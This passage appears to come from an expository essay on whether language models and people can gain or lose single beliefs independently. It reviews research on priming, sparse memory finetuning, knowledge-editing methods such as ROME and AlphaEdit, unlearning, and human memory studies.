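Surprising facts also seem to last. In the 2024 experiments, a model that had seen a text of this kind only ten times could still predict some of its keywords after 10,000 more training steps on other material. It forgot the sensible and scrambled versions much faster.

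### Two ways to reduce priming

One remedy is to rewrite the text so that the keyword is less surprising. For example, instead of saying that ripe bananas are vermilion, the new version says that they are a bright red-orange, more accurately described as vermilion. Sun and colleagues tried this on the 48 texts that had caused the most priming. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Simply rewording the texts reduced priming less.

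But the score measures only the keyword. The rewritten sentence spreads the surprise over several words, and the model may now be more likely to call sand red or orange, which the score would miss. So some of the reduction could be a shift from the keyword to other words.

The second remedy avoids this problem because it leaves the text alone. After training, Sun and colleagues cancelled the largest 8% of the changes to the weights and kept the rest. In PaLM-2 this cut priming by a median of 96%, with little effect on how well the model had learned the text or on its general ability to predict words. The other two models gave similar results. They found the method by accident, since the usual practice is to keep the largest changes and discard the small ones. When they kept only the largest 15%, both the learning and the priming survived.

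So the same shared weights can hold the new text without most of the unwarranted spread to other answers. As in the three-weight memory, though, ordinary training doesn't reach that solution by itself.

### Training only a few slots

Another approach is to build the model so that each input uses only a small part of its memory. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, did this with a memory layer, which takes the place of one of the model's ordinary layers. It is a large table of slots, and each slot has a key and a value, both of them lists of numbers. For every token, the layer works as follows:

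1. It converts the model's current activity into a query, which is another list of numbers.
2. It compares the query with the keys and picks the slots that match best. Lin and colleagues used four queries per token and took the best 32 slots for each, out of a million.
3. It adds up the values of those slots, giving more weight to better matches, and passes the result on to the rest of the model.

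To teach a fact, the researchers changed only the values of certain slots. They didn't choose the slots that the new fact used most, because some of those also help with grammar or general knowledge. They compared the slots' use on the new fact with their use on 1,000 batches of ordinary web text:

slot score = share of the new fact's look-ups that go to this slot × log(1,001 / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of ordinary batches that used the slot. If all 1,000 used it, the logarithm is zero and training does not change the slot. If only nine did, the logarithm is about 4.6. Search engines use the same formula, called TF-IDF, to find the words that distinguish a document. Training can then change only the 500 slots with the highest scores, and the rest of the model stays fixed.

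This completely protects some old answers. The keys and the layers that produce the queries do not change, so the model still looks up the same slots for an old question. If none of those slots has changed, the answer is exactly the same as before. The method also comes fairly close to atomistic learning, since the model trains only on the new fact, in several phrasings. It needs a record of the old material, but only a count for each slot.

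Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, then tested it on a different set of general-knowledge questions. With full finetuning, which can change every weight, its score on those questions fell by 89%. With low-rank finetuning (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, it fell by 71%. With sparse updating it fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. The model forgot more when training could change every memory slot that the new facts used, so the memory layer alone was not enough to keep forgetting this low.

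An 11% fall is still a loss, and it came after 1,000 facts, so we can't infer from it what one fact would do. The test also doesn't measure priming. A model could keep most of its general knowledge and still answer "79" to a few questions about mammals.

Later work found a less favourable balance between learning and forgetting. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced some layers of Qwen-2.5, an existing model with half a billion weights, with memory layers and retrained those before teaching the model anything new. Sparse updating again caused less forgetting than full finetuning, but the best rule for choosing which memory slots to update depended on the material. TF-IDF preserved more old knowledge in one task, while a rule the team devised did better in another.

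The same team then measured the trade-off more exactly. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, trained the same small model on 60,000 medical exam questions and used trivia questions to check for forgetting. The figures are changes in percentage points:

| Method | Medical exam | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse updating | +2.5 | −0.4 |
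| Low-rank finetuning | +4.6 | −6.3 |
| Full finetuning | +5.4 | −9.3 |

Sparse updating caused very little forgetting, but the model also learned only about half as much as it did with the other methods. Forgetting stayed this low only when the researchers added memory layers alongside the original ones. When they replaced the original layers instead, the trivia score fell by 5 to 8 points, and the model learned even less about medicine. These figures do not contradict Lin and colleagues' result, because exam practice is a different task from learning separate facts, but they suggest that a method that limits forgetting sometimes limits learning too.

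### Does the fact have a place of its own?

A fact that occupies a few slots looks more like a node in a semantic network than anything in Network A. Lin and colleagues tried to count the slots a fact uses. They taught the model each fact in several phrasings and looked for the slots it used for every phrasing and for the question. They usually found between 100 and 500. For the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, they found 169, and training 25 slots was enough for the model to give the correct answer, Vienna.

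In their 2024 experiments with false facts, Sun and colleagues found no such compact record in an ordinary model. They could undo the smallest 90% of the changes to the weights without erasing the fact, while undoing the largest 20% erased it completely. They described the memory as sparse, but a tenth of the weights in a model with eight billion is about 800 million.

The slots are a much better candidate for separate storage, but the evidence doesn't show that they belong to one fact. Lin and colleagues identified them as the slots the model uses for every phrasing of a fact, and it may use them for other facts too. If each fact needed 100 to 500 slots to itself, a million slots would hold only 2,000 to 10,000 facts. The model can know more than that because it also stores knowledge outside the table, but the figure suggests that facts will have to share slots if the table is to hold many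 of them. A more direct test would be to restore the 25 slots to their old values and see whether the model forgets only the cat's name.

Records of facts can be separate even when the same machinery reads them all. In a semantic network, for example, one search procedure serves all the nodes. A language model would also rely on shared machinery even if each fact had its own slots, because the values in those slots have no effect unless the rest of the network produces the right query and can interpret what comes back.

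### Isolated facts and background stories

Propositional modularity requires that a new fact leave old ones undisturbed, and also that beliefs combine to produce new ones. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to state a fact without being able to use it much.

In their method, a copy of the model reads the new information and answers questions about it. The model then learns to give the same answers, usually without seeing the information. In one version, the questions simply ask for the new fact, such as who the chief executive of McDonald's is. In the other, the fact is a step towards something else, as in a question about the slogan of the company that Robert Sterling leads. (Sterling is an invented person.)

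Both versions of the training used 341 implausible facts, such as that baseball comes from Japan. After training on direct questions, Qwen3, a model with 32 billion weights, correctly answered 99.8% of direct questions but only 36% of indirect questions, which required it to combine the new facts with other knowledge. After training on indirect questions, it correctly answered 98.6% of the direct questions and 89% of the indirect ones.

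Gao and colleagues also compared giving the copy a bare statement of the fact with giving it a short invented news story that explained how the fact came about. The table shows how often Qwen3 could answer questions that depended on new facts after training on indirect questions with only the final answers to imitate. The realistic facts were changes such as a new chief executive or head of government.

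| Questions | Story | Bare statement |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic, one new fact, immediate answer | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Realistic, one new fact, step-by-step reasoning | 94.4% | 81.7% |
| Realistic, two or three new facts, step-by-step reasoning | 99.0% | 72.9% |
| Implausible, immediate answer | 89.0% | 77.0% |
| Implausible, step-by-step reasoning | 43.6% | 16.3% |

Stories helped in every row but the first, and they helped most when the model had to reason in steps. (The third row is based on only 32 questions.) The gap between stories and bare statements was far larger when the model also learned to imitate the copy's reasoning. With that added training, the model got 83% of the indirect questions about the implausible facts right after stories and 4% after bare statements.

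The researchers found that part of the gap came from how the copy reasoned about a bare statement. Its reasoning often accepted the statement only for the sake of the question, as in one passage that read "even if it's conflicting with real-world knowledge, I have to go with it". The model trained on this reasoning learned to treat the statement the same way, and when asked later it answered from what it had known before. This is a simpler explanation for that part of the gap than the idea that beliefs aren't independent units, and that perhaps a model can't acquire a usable fact without a cluster of related ones.

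A person told without explanation that baseball comes from Japan would be sceptical too. Common sense allows that people need reasons before they accept something, and that a belief is useful only with the right background. Qwen3 already had that background, since it had learned about McDonald's before it was taught about Robert Sterling. The first row fits this reading, because the new facts there were believable and the model used them equally well whether they came as bare statements or as stories. So the comparison is better evidence of when a model accepts a fact than of whether an accepted fact can be held on its own.

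It is not always clear whether the model has accepted a fact. After learning implausible facts from stories, it gave the new answer to 98.6% of direct questions when it answered immediately, but to only 72.3% when it reasoned first. Sometimes it recalled the new fact, called it fictional and returned to the old answer. We usually assume that a person either believes that baseball comes from Japan or does not, however long they take to answer, though people also sometimes take back an answer after thinking about it.

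Bare statements often disturbed other answers slightly less, which seemed to be an advantage. With training on reasoning about the implausible facts, the model correctly answered 97.2% of questions about neighbouring facts after bare statements and 87.1% after stories. But it could recall only 2.2% of the new facts presented as bare statements, and training that teaches a model almost nothing is unlikely to change its other answers much. Locality scores like these are informative only alongside a measure of how well the model learned the new fact.

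### Facts outside the weights

A model can also use a fact without being trained on it. A user can state the fact in the prompt, or a program can keep a file of notes and add the relevant ones to each question. Each note is stored separately, so someone can add or delete one without changing the other notes or the model's weights.

Putting a new fact in the prompt can interfere with a model's other answers, even though no weights change. Gao and colleagues tested a method that retrieves new facts from a store and adds them to the prompt with worked examples. The model answered questions about neighbouring facts less well than it did with their own training method, because the retrieved text interfered with its answers. Deleting that text would remove the interference, but while it is in the prompt, the model can apply it to questions it isn't relevant to.

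Sun and colleagues also put their 1,320 texts in the prompt instead of training on them. The link between how surprising a keyword was and the amount of priming became much weaker, though it was still visible for some words, such as "electrician". In the prompt, they told the model to accept the text as true and said that many strange consequences followed from it, which came close to asking the model to apply the new information elsewhere.

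## Can a single fact be rewritten or deleted in the weights?

Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that Network A's weights, though they look like a jumble, might contain a separate, still unnoticed record of each proposition. A word processor may similarly scatter the parts of one sentence across many addresses in a computer's memory, making the sentence hard to locate. The computer still stores each sentence separately, in the sense that a programmer who knew the system well enough could erase one without changing the others.

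They admitted that this was possible, that they had no argument against it, and that finding such records would seriously undermine their case. But they thought critics had to show that hidden records were likely, and in 1990 they saw no serious reason to think they were.

Researchers can now try to change a single fact in a language model by making a targeted edit to its weights, a method called knowledge editing. If the model stores each fact separately, they should be able to find one and rewrite it without affecting the rest.

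### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an editing method called ROME, short for rank-one model editing. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block with two tables of weights. The first helps produce a list of numbers, k, which reflects what the model has read so far. The second, W, converts k into the block's output, v = Wk. ROME is based on treating k as a key and v as the value the model looks up with it. For instance, the key might represent the Space Needle, and the value might carry information about it, including that it is in Seattle. This is the three-weight memory on a larger scale, with a list of outputs instead of one.

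Researchers used a technique called causal tracing to find out which blocks matter when a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, a text such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states. They then added random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which usually stopped it from predicting "Seattle". Finally, they repeated the noisy run with one internal state restored and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward blocks in the middle layers mattered much more than attention, the mechanism that copies information from earlier words.

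ROME edits one of these blocks in three steps:

1. Find the key. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the keys at the last token. Call the result k\*.
2. Find the value. Search for an output, v\*, that makes the model complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that it goes on treating the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.
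3. Change W so that k\* retrieves v\*:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and C is a table that summarises how heavily keys from a sample of Wikipedia text use each direction. If C treated all directions alike, this would be the delta rule with a learning rate of 1. Dividing by C steers the change away from directions that ordinary text uses a lot. The output for any other key k′ changes by

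(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

This equals the size of the correction times the overlap between the keys, as before, but overlap in heavily used directions now counts for less.

The three-weight memory shows how much this can help. Its weights were (1, 0, 0), and using the delta rule to correct its answer for the input (0.6, 0.8, 0) lowered the old answer from 1 to 0.64. If C instead comes from a sample in which the old input (1, 0, 0) appeared 100 times and (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) appeared once each, ROME's formula gives weights of about (0.994, −0.746, 0). The new answer is exactly right, and the old one falls only to 0.994.

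In GPT-2 XL, this kind of edit can change all of the roughly 10 million weights in W. But the change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row (hence "rank one"), so about 8,000 numbers are enough to specify it.

In one example, researchers used ROME to make GPT-2 XL say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The model then described Curie as a physician in various contexts. It still placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy, an error it had also made before the edit. With two other editing methods, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist too. However, the model edited with ROME also wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, which, unlike his being a physician, hardly follows from his working in medicine.

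Meng and colleagues tested ROME more widely on CounterFact, a collection of false facts. They checked whether the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one, whether it still did when they rephrased the prompt, and whether it kept the old answer for neighbouring subjects (for the Space Needle, other things in Seattle). After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in 100% of cases and 96.4% of rephrasings. It preferred the old answer for neighbours 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary finetuning of one layer taught the new fact equally well, but the model then preferred the old answer for neighbours only 40.4% of the time.

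So one edit did little damage to facts that closely resembled its target, but it also changed less than a full belief. ROME's edits work in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) reports that editing methods for ordinary language models improve answers to reversed questions by less than three percentage points. The researchers had more success with diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They fitted each edit to several partly hidden versions of a statement, in both directions, and raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another. They concluded that, in these models, questions about one fact draw on a region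 of internal states. An edit fitted to a single state will therefore miss some of the questions.

### Editing many facts and protecting the rest

ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, presented in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), handles about a hundred times as many edits as other methods could, and it spreads each change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes both methods as ways of balancing new facts against old ones. ROME requires the new key to retrieve exactly the new value, while MEMIT accepts small errors so that it can solve for many facts together. If K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, R the corrections they need, and K₀ the keys of facts to preserve, then MEMIT's change to a layer is

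change in W = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This is a compromise, so the outputs for old facts usually change a little. AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to leave them exactly the same. It collects the keys for 100,000 random facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions in which these keys have almost no component, and restricts the change in W to those directions. The same method preserved the old item in the three-weight memory, and here too it works only if the new key has a component in those directions.

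The protection is approximate, partly because the 100,000 facts are only a sample of the facts stored in the model. Directions that real keys never use are also rare, so the method also treats directions the sample barely uses as unused.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, in batches of 100, and scored it on CounterFact. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got very similar results after 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table gives percentages, and its last two rows come from the reproducibility study.

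| Llama 3 (8B) | New fact | Rephrased | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME, 2,000 edits | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT, 2,000 edits | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 edits | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 edits | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 edits | 69.4 | 60.8 | 52.9 |

All three scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model that chose between them at random would score about 50. After 2,000 edits with ROME or MEMIT, the model did no better than chance on neighbouring facts. AlphaEdit did much better, but it still lost more than 20 points on them despite the mathematical guarantee. Presumably many of the neighbours were not in the sample, and their keys partly overlapped with the changes.

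### What happens after thousands of edits?

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already described how models deteriorate as edits accumulate. As the researchers edited GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, one fact at a time, its scores on neighbouring facts fell steadily. It also forgot some earlier edits, though MEMIT caused only a little over a third as much of this forgetting as ROME. The decline could end in sudden collapse, and a single edit sometimes disabled the model. This happened more often with ROME than with MEMIT.

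AlphaEdit delays the collapse. Fang and colleagues found that Llama 3 kept its general language abilities through 3,000 edits, while other methods had nearly destroyed them by 2,000. But after 5,000 edits, Suresh and Hariharan found that scores for new facts, rephrasings and neighbouring facts were all close to 50 in each of the four models they tested. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1.

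Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may use up the free directions, as three items do in the three-weight memory. However, GPT-J's score for new facts rose back from 48% at 5,000 edits to 98% at 10,000. If the model had simply run out of room, its score should not have recovered with more edits. The researchers left open whether the recovery was real or caused by a fault in the test.

After 2,000 edits, the models also often wrote incoherent text, which the table does not show. This happened even after the researchers corrected an apparent bug in the text-generation code, and they couldn't tell whether the edits or another software fault caused it. If the edits did, a model can assign a higher probability to the right city for the Space Needle while losing the ability to write coherently about the building.

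Five thousand is not a large number of beliefs for a person to acquire. A method that can change a model's beliefs one at a time, but ruins the model after a few thousand changes, captures only part of what common sense says about Henry.

### Do the consequences follow?

When someone learns that a country has a new president, they can usually work out that it has a new first lady too. RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and others, tests whether edited models can make this kind of inference. Its questions cover logical consequences of an edit, combinations of the new fact with others, other names for the same subject, and facts that the edit should not change.

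In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran these tests on a Llama 3 model, undoing each edit before making the next. With MEMIT, the model learned 99.8% of the edited facts but correctly answered only 18.6% of the questions about their logical consequences. Finetuning did about as badly.

Some of these failures come from flaws in the benchmark. Suppose an edit gives a model the belief that someone graduated from a certain university, and the model is then asked which city that person lived in. If the model already placed the university in a different city from the one the benchmark expects, its answer will be marked wrong even if it reasoned correctly from its beliefs. Dong and colleagues made versions of the benchmark that avoid this problem.

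Their own method improved the score to 58.7%, but it did so by making more edits. It takes general rules from a database, such as that a child's mother is usually the father's spouse. When someone edits the father, the method queries the model for his spouse and then edits the mother to match. The success rate for the original edits dropped to 90.0%, partly because MEMIT performs poorly on several edits about the same subject.

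The rules sometimes allow more than one result. If an edit makes Alice and Carol sisters, either Alice's father or Carol's father may have to change, and the rule that sisters share a father doesn't determine which. The traveller who gave up her belief about the train faced the same kind of choice.

An edited model can pass the test for side changes even if it misses the consequences of the new fact. If anything, these edits are too isolated, because we ordinarily expect a belief to lead to other beliefs. If a model outputs the new president's name but still lists the old president's wife as first lady, and rarely does better on other consequences, it is doubtful that the edit gave it the belief. The model may be closer to Mrs T, who could still say that McKinley was assassinated but didn't know whether he was dead.

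### Do other facts about the same subject survive?

The neighbours in CounterFact are facts about other subjects. An edit puts facts about the same subject at greater risk, because ordinary language models process text from left to right. At the end of "Space Needle", the model has not yet processed the words that show whether the sentence is about its location, its height or its architect. Guo and colleagues explain that the model gathers information about the subject at this point and later selects the information relevant to the question.

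ROME takes its key from this point, so all sentences that begin with "The Space Needle" use practically the same key. Their overlap in the formula is close to 1, so an edit that changes the value for one question changes it in the same way for the others. No method can both change what this key retrieves and protect it. The edit must instead find a new value that produces "Paris" when the question is about the city and still gives the old answers to everything else. ROME's penalty on changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" helps preserve those answers, but it protects only the general category.

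Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both sides of the problem. For each edit, they collected related facts that should change with it and facts that should stay the same. If an edit moves a footballer to a new club, for example, facts that depend on the club should change, but the player's nationality should not. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J:

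| Method | Facts that should change and did | Facts that should stay but changed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

The last column counts facts the model got right before the edit and wrong after it. By this measure, the average edit disturbed nearly two thirds of the facts it should have left unchanged.

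That is far worse than Meng and colleagues' result for ROME on the same model, where the neighbour score fell only from 83.0% to 78.9%. Two differences probably explain most of the gap. Meng and colleagues tested facts about other subjects, while Huang and colleagues included facts about the subject of the edit. Meng and colleagues also checked only whether the old answer was still more probable than the one the edit had inserted. A model that now calls a Spanish footballer Italian would fail Huang and colleagues' stricter test, but it would pass this check if it gave "Spain" a higher probability than the inserted answer.

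Huang and colleagues also found that facts changed more often when their keys were closer to the edited key, as the overlap formula predicts, and when they lay in a dense cluster of other facts. Their method sets the values for all the related facts together and rejects edits that look too risky. It improved the scores for wanted and unwanted changes by at least 7%.

An edit to a footballer's club fails the test for side changes if it also changes his nationality. Such a failure suggests that these methods edit the model's information about a subject, which is more than a single proposition.

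### Is the fact stored where the edit works?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their account of where facts are stored. Causal tracing had pointed to the middle layers, and on average edits to those layers worked best. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing also matched the best layer to edit for individual facts. If one fact is stored in layer 5 and another in layer 17, the best layer to edit should differ too.

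"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used causal tracing to estimate which layers of GPT-J stored each of 652 facts the model knew. Many appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit this model. The researchers then edited each fact at a range of layers and scored how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in this score, and adding each fact's tracing result raised that to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing placed there more strongly.

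ROME worked at almost every layer Hase and colleagues tried, with an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at all the others except the last. They suggest that each layer adds information to what earlier layers have produced, so an edit in one layer can override a fact that comes from another. On their account, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) reports a similar result for masked diffusion models. The best layers to edit overlapped with those identified by tracing, but did not match them exactly. Tracing also showed that recall was more spread out in diffusion models than in comparable ordinary ones.

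Causal tracing may still be right about where a model's information is when it recalls a fact. But a successful edit does not confirm that the old fact was in the weights that changed. A librarian can give readers the right date by pasting a correction on a book's cover, but this doesn't show that the misprinted date was on the cover.

### Can a model lose one fact?

The edits described so far replace one answer with another. Henry, by contrast, forgets where the keys are without coming to believe that they are somewhere else. Unlearning is the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model. In their survey *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose judging it by how thoroughly it suppresses the target, how well neighbouring knowledge survives, and whether the model's other abilities remain stable. They also propose testing whether anyone can still extract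 the information.

Hase and colleagues also tested a simple form of deletion, in which they changed the weights to make the right answer less probable. For example, they lowered the probability of "Spain" after "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Here too, tracing hardly helped to predict which edits would succeed, although one might expect knowing where a fact is to be more useful for erasing it than for overriding it.

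This example also shows why deletion is hard to define. Someone who had forgotten everything about the Autonomous University of Madrid except its name would still say it was in Spain. To stop giving that answer, they would also have to forget that Madrid is in Spain, or stop drawing an obvious inference. Likewise, a network that unlearns the answer "Spain" must also lose some related knowledge or ability, and that loss would not be evidence against the facts being stored separately.

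A model can still hold information about a fact after training makes the right answer improbable. If a university is in Spain, a person who has no idea where it is would consider Spain about as likely as other countries of similar size. If a model gives Spain a much lower probability than those countries, its weights must still contain information that singles out the right answer.

Retraining can help distinguish deletion from suppression. If the network relearned the deleted fact faster than it learned a comparable new one, that would show that some trace had survived. Stronger evidence of suppression would be the fact coming back after slight training on other facts that don't imply it, because that training wouldn't have supplied the answer again. This is plausible, since language models trained on new biographies have recovered older facts without seeing them again.

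Suppressing a fact may be enough to fit the common-sense idea of losing a single belief. If Henry can't remember all afternoon where the keys are and then it comes back to him, something happened to one memory and not to the others, whether or not we say he had forgotten. A model that could no longer produce one fact, but was otherwise unchanged, would be like Henry in at least that respect. We would learn little from this about whether the fact had its own place in the weights.

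### Have the hidden records turned up?

The word-processor objection assumes that a system must store its items separately if someone who knew enough could change one and leave the rest alone. Editing comes fairly close to doing this for a single fact, provided the other facts concern other subjects. But a distributed memory can allow this too, as the four-weight memory did for anyone who knew its two inputs. Editors of language models are in a similar position because their methods rely on a large sample of the model's keys, so they would expect some success whether or not the model stored its facts separately.

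A critic who wanted to undermine the 1990 argument in the way that paper suggests would need to find the records that the network itself had made. The evidence from editing mostly suggests that edits don't do this. They work in layers where the old fact does not seem to be stored, and they need not remove anything. ROME leaves the original weights in place and adds a correction to them, so the information that led to "Seattle" may well still be there, overridden by the correction.

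The inserted fact is more likely to be stored as a separate record than the fact it replaces. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), the rank-one correction leaves a pattern in the weights that can reveal the edited layer and even the kind of relation edited, such as a building's location. Facts learned in ordinary training have no single correction to look for, because they build up through many small changes, each of which usually serves many texts at once.

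Tracing gives critics some support, because it suggests that language models retrieve information about a subject at a fairly definite stage, which is more structure than anyone found in Network A. The hidden-storage objection would be much stronger if future work showed that each subject's entry divides into separate parts for separate facts. Current editing methods have not found such parts, and they damage other facts about the same subject, which is a reason to doubt that the parts exist.

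## Do people gain and lose beliefs one at a time?

Someone who hears where the keys are will usually remember it without forgetting any history or arithmetic. Networks keep failing to meet this standard, but people don't always meet it either. The participants in Barnes and Underwood's experiment lost about half of one word list while learning another.

Nobody can retest all of a person's beliefs before and after teaching them something new. Psychologists have instead studied patients with brain damage, memory for small sets of material, and tasks that people and networks can both learn.

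### Learning from one telling

Learning an arbitrary fact quickly depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobes, and on the regions around it. In 1957 Scoville and Milner described a patient, HM, who had lost much of this area on both sides of his brain in an operation. His intellect was intact and he remembered the distant past, but he had profound difficulty learning anything new. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) reviewed studies of patients like him in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. Seeing two unrelated words together once can affect how healthy people respond later. In people with profound amnesia, a single exposure does not have this effect, though many repetitions can. Yet these patients learn some things normally, such as how to trace a figure seen in a mirror, or what the patterns in a set have in common.

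McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain has two learning systems because no single network with shared weights can both learn quickly and keep its knowledge in order. On their account, a new fact becomes a lasting memory in stages:

1. The hippocampal system stores the new experience quickly.
2. It later reinstates the memory in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which holds long-established knowledge.
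3. Each reinstatement changes the connections in the neocortex only a little. Other material comes up in between, so the neocortex learns the new item mixed in with old ones.
4. Eventually the neocortex can produce the memory without help.

If this is right, damage to the hippocampal system should destroy recent memories and spare old ones. It often does. In some severe human cases the lost period goes back 15 years or more, while in rats it covers days or weeks. In two of the rat studies, rats operated on within a day of an experience later performed at chance when tested on it, but rats operated on after a longer delay did much better. Ordinary fading would produce the opposite pattern, since the older memories had had more time to fade.

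A brain with two systems can avoid the temporary lapse that Ans and Rousset's main network had during pseudo-rehearsal. The hippocampal system can supply the new fact from the start while the neocortex keeps supplying the old ones.

But in this theory, a new memory stays separate from established knowledge only for a time, and then the two mix. A person with a memory like this could appear from their answers to change one belief at a time, even though their oldest beliefs weren't stored separately from each other.

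### Facts that fit and facts that don't

McClelland and colleagues used a network designed by David Rumelhart to show why the neocortex might need to learn slowly. The network had learned about two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. Each input paired one of these with a relation, as in "robin can", and the network had to switch on every correct completion ("grow", "move" and "fly"). The researchers then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly.

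When trained on the penguin alone, the network learned quickly, but it also began to treat all the other animals, and to a lesser extent the plants, as able to swim and unable to fly. When the penguin facts were mixed with the old material, the network learned them much more slowly but with very little interference. This experiment is close to the single-fact test missing from the 1989 experiments. The network failed that test when trained on the penguin alone, because the fact that penguins can't fly is no reason to think that robins can't.

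A later experiment with rats seemed to conflict with the theory, because the neocortex took in new facts within two days. *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information* (McClelland, 2013) describes the study, which Tse and others published in 2007. Rats gradually learned where in an arena to dig for each of six flavours of food. The researchers then replaced two of the flavours with new ones, buried in new places nearby, and gave the rats one trial with each. The next day the rats searched in the right new place far more than anywhere else. A day later the researchers damaged the rats' hippocampus, and after recovering, the rats still remembered both the old and new locations. But in an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats did not improve after one trial with each of two new flavours.

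McClelland pointed out that the penguin was an awkward example because it conflicted with what the network already knew about birds. He taught the same network about a trout, which swims like other fish, or a cardinal, which flies like other birds. It learned either one quickly and with little interference, even when he trained it on the new animal alone. In a second simulation, facts of this kind also produced larger changes in the connections that mattered for learning them. Again, larger weight changes did not mean more interference.

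According to the revised theory, people can learn about both trout and penguins quickly. The neocortex can learn about the trout almost at once, but memory of the penguin depends on the hippocampal system until the neocortex has slowly adjusted to include it. In Sun and colleagues' language models, surprising texts also disturbed other answers more than unsurprising ones did, but the models had no second system to store the new material in the meantime.

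Some researchers doubt that memory needs two systems. Hewson, Sloman and Dubova (2024), in *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules*, argue that the early networks forgot so much because they were too small. They taught networks one set of pairs, then a second set that matched the same inputs with different outputs. The networks had between half and 100 times the number of hidden units needed to memorise the material, and those with more than they needed retained more of both the individual pairs and the rule behind them. But as they describe the task, nothing in the input indicates which set a question is about. A network can give only one output for a given input, so it couldn't keep both answers available, whereas people can recall either answer when told which set is meant.

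### Does a new answer push out the old one?

Word lists can also show whether people lose an old item *because* they have learned a particular new one. Suppose someone has learned two partners for "dax", one from each list, and tries to recall both. If new partners overwrite old ones, people should tend to forget the old partners of the syllables whose new partners they know best. In a 1971 review, the psychologist Edwin Martin argued that this doesn't happen. Remembering one partner appeared to be independent of remembering the other. For example, if people recalled 50% of the old partners and 80% of the new ones, they would recall both for about 40% of the syllables.

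That is what we would expect if people lost the old associations separately, but Douglas Hintzman pointed out a weakness in the argument the following year. Some people have better memories than others, and some syllables are easier than others. Both differences make it more likely that someone who remembers one partner will also remember the other. This could cancel out a real tendency for new partners to displace old ones, and recall of the two would look independent in the combined results even though it wasn't.

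People can also weaken one memory by recalling another. In *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (1994), Anderson, Bjork and Bjork had participants study pairs made up of a category and one of its members, such as "fruit, orange" and "fruit, banana". The participants then practised recalling half the members of half the categories from hints like "fruit, or—". On a later test, they remembered the practised words best. They remembered the other members of those categories worst, recalling them roughly ten percentage points less often than words from categories they hadn't practised at all.

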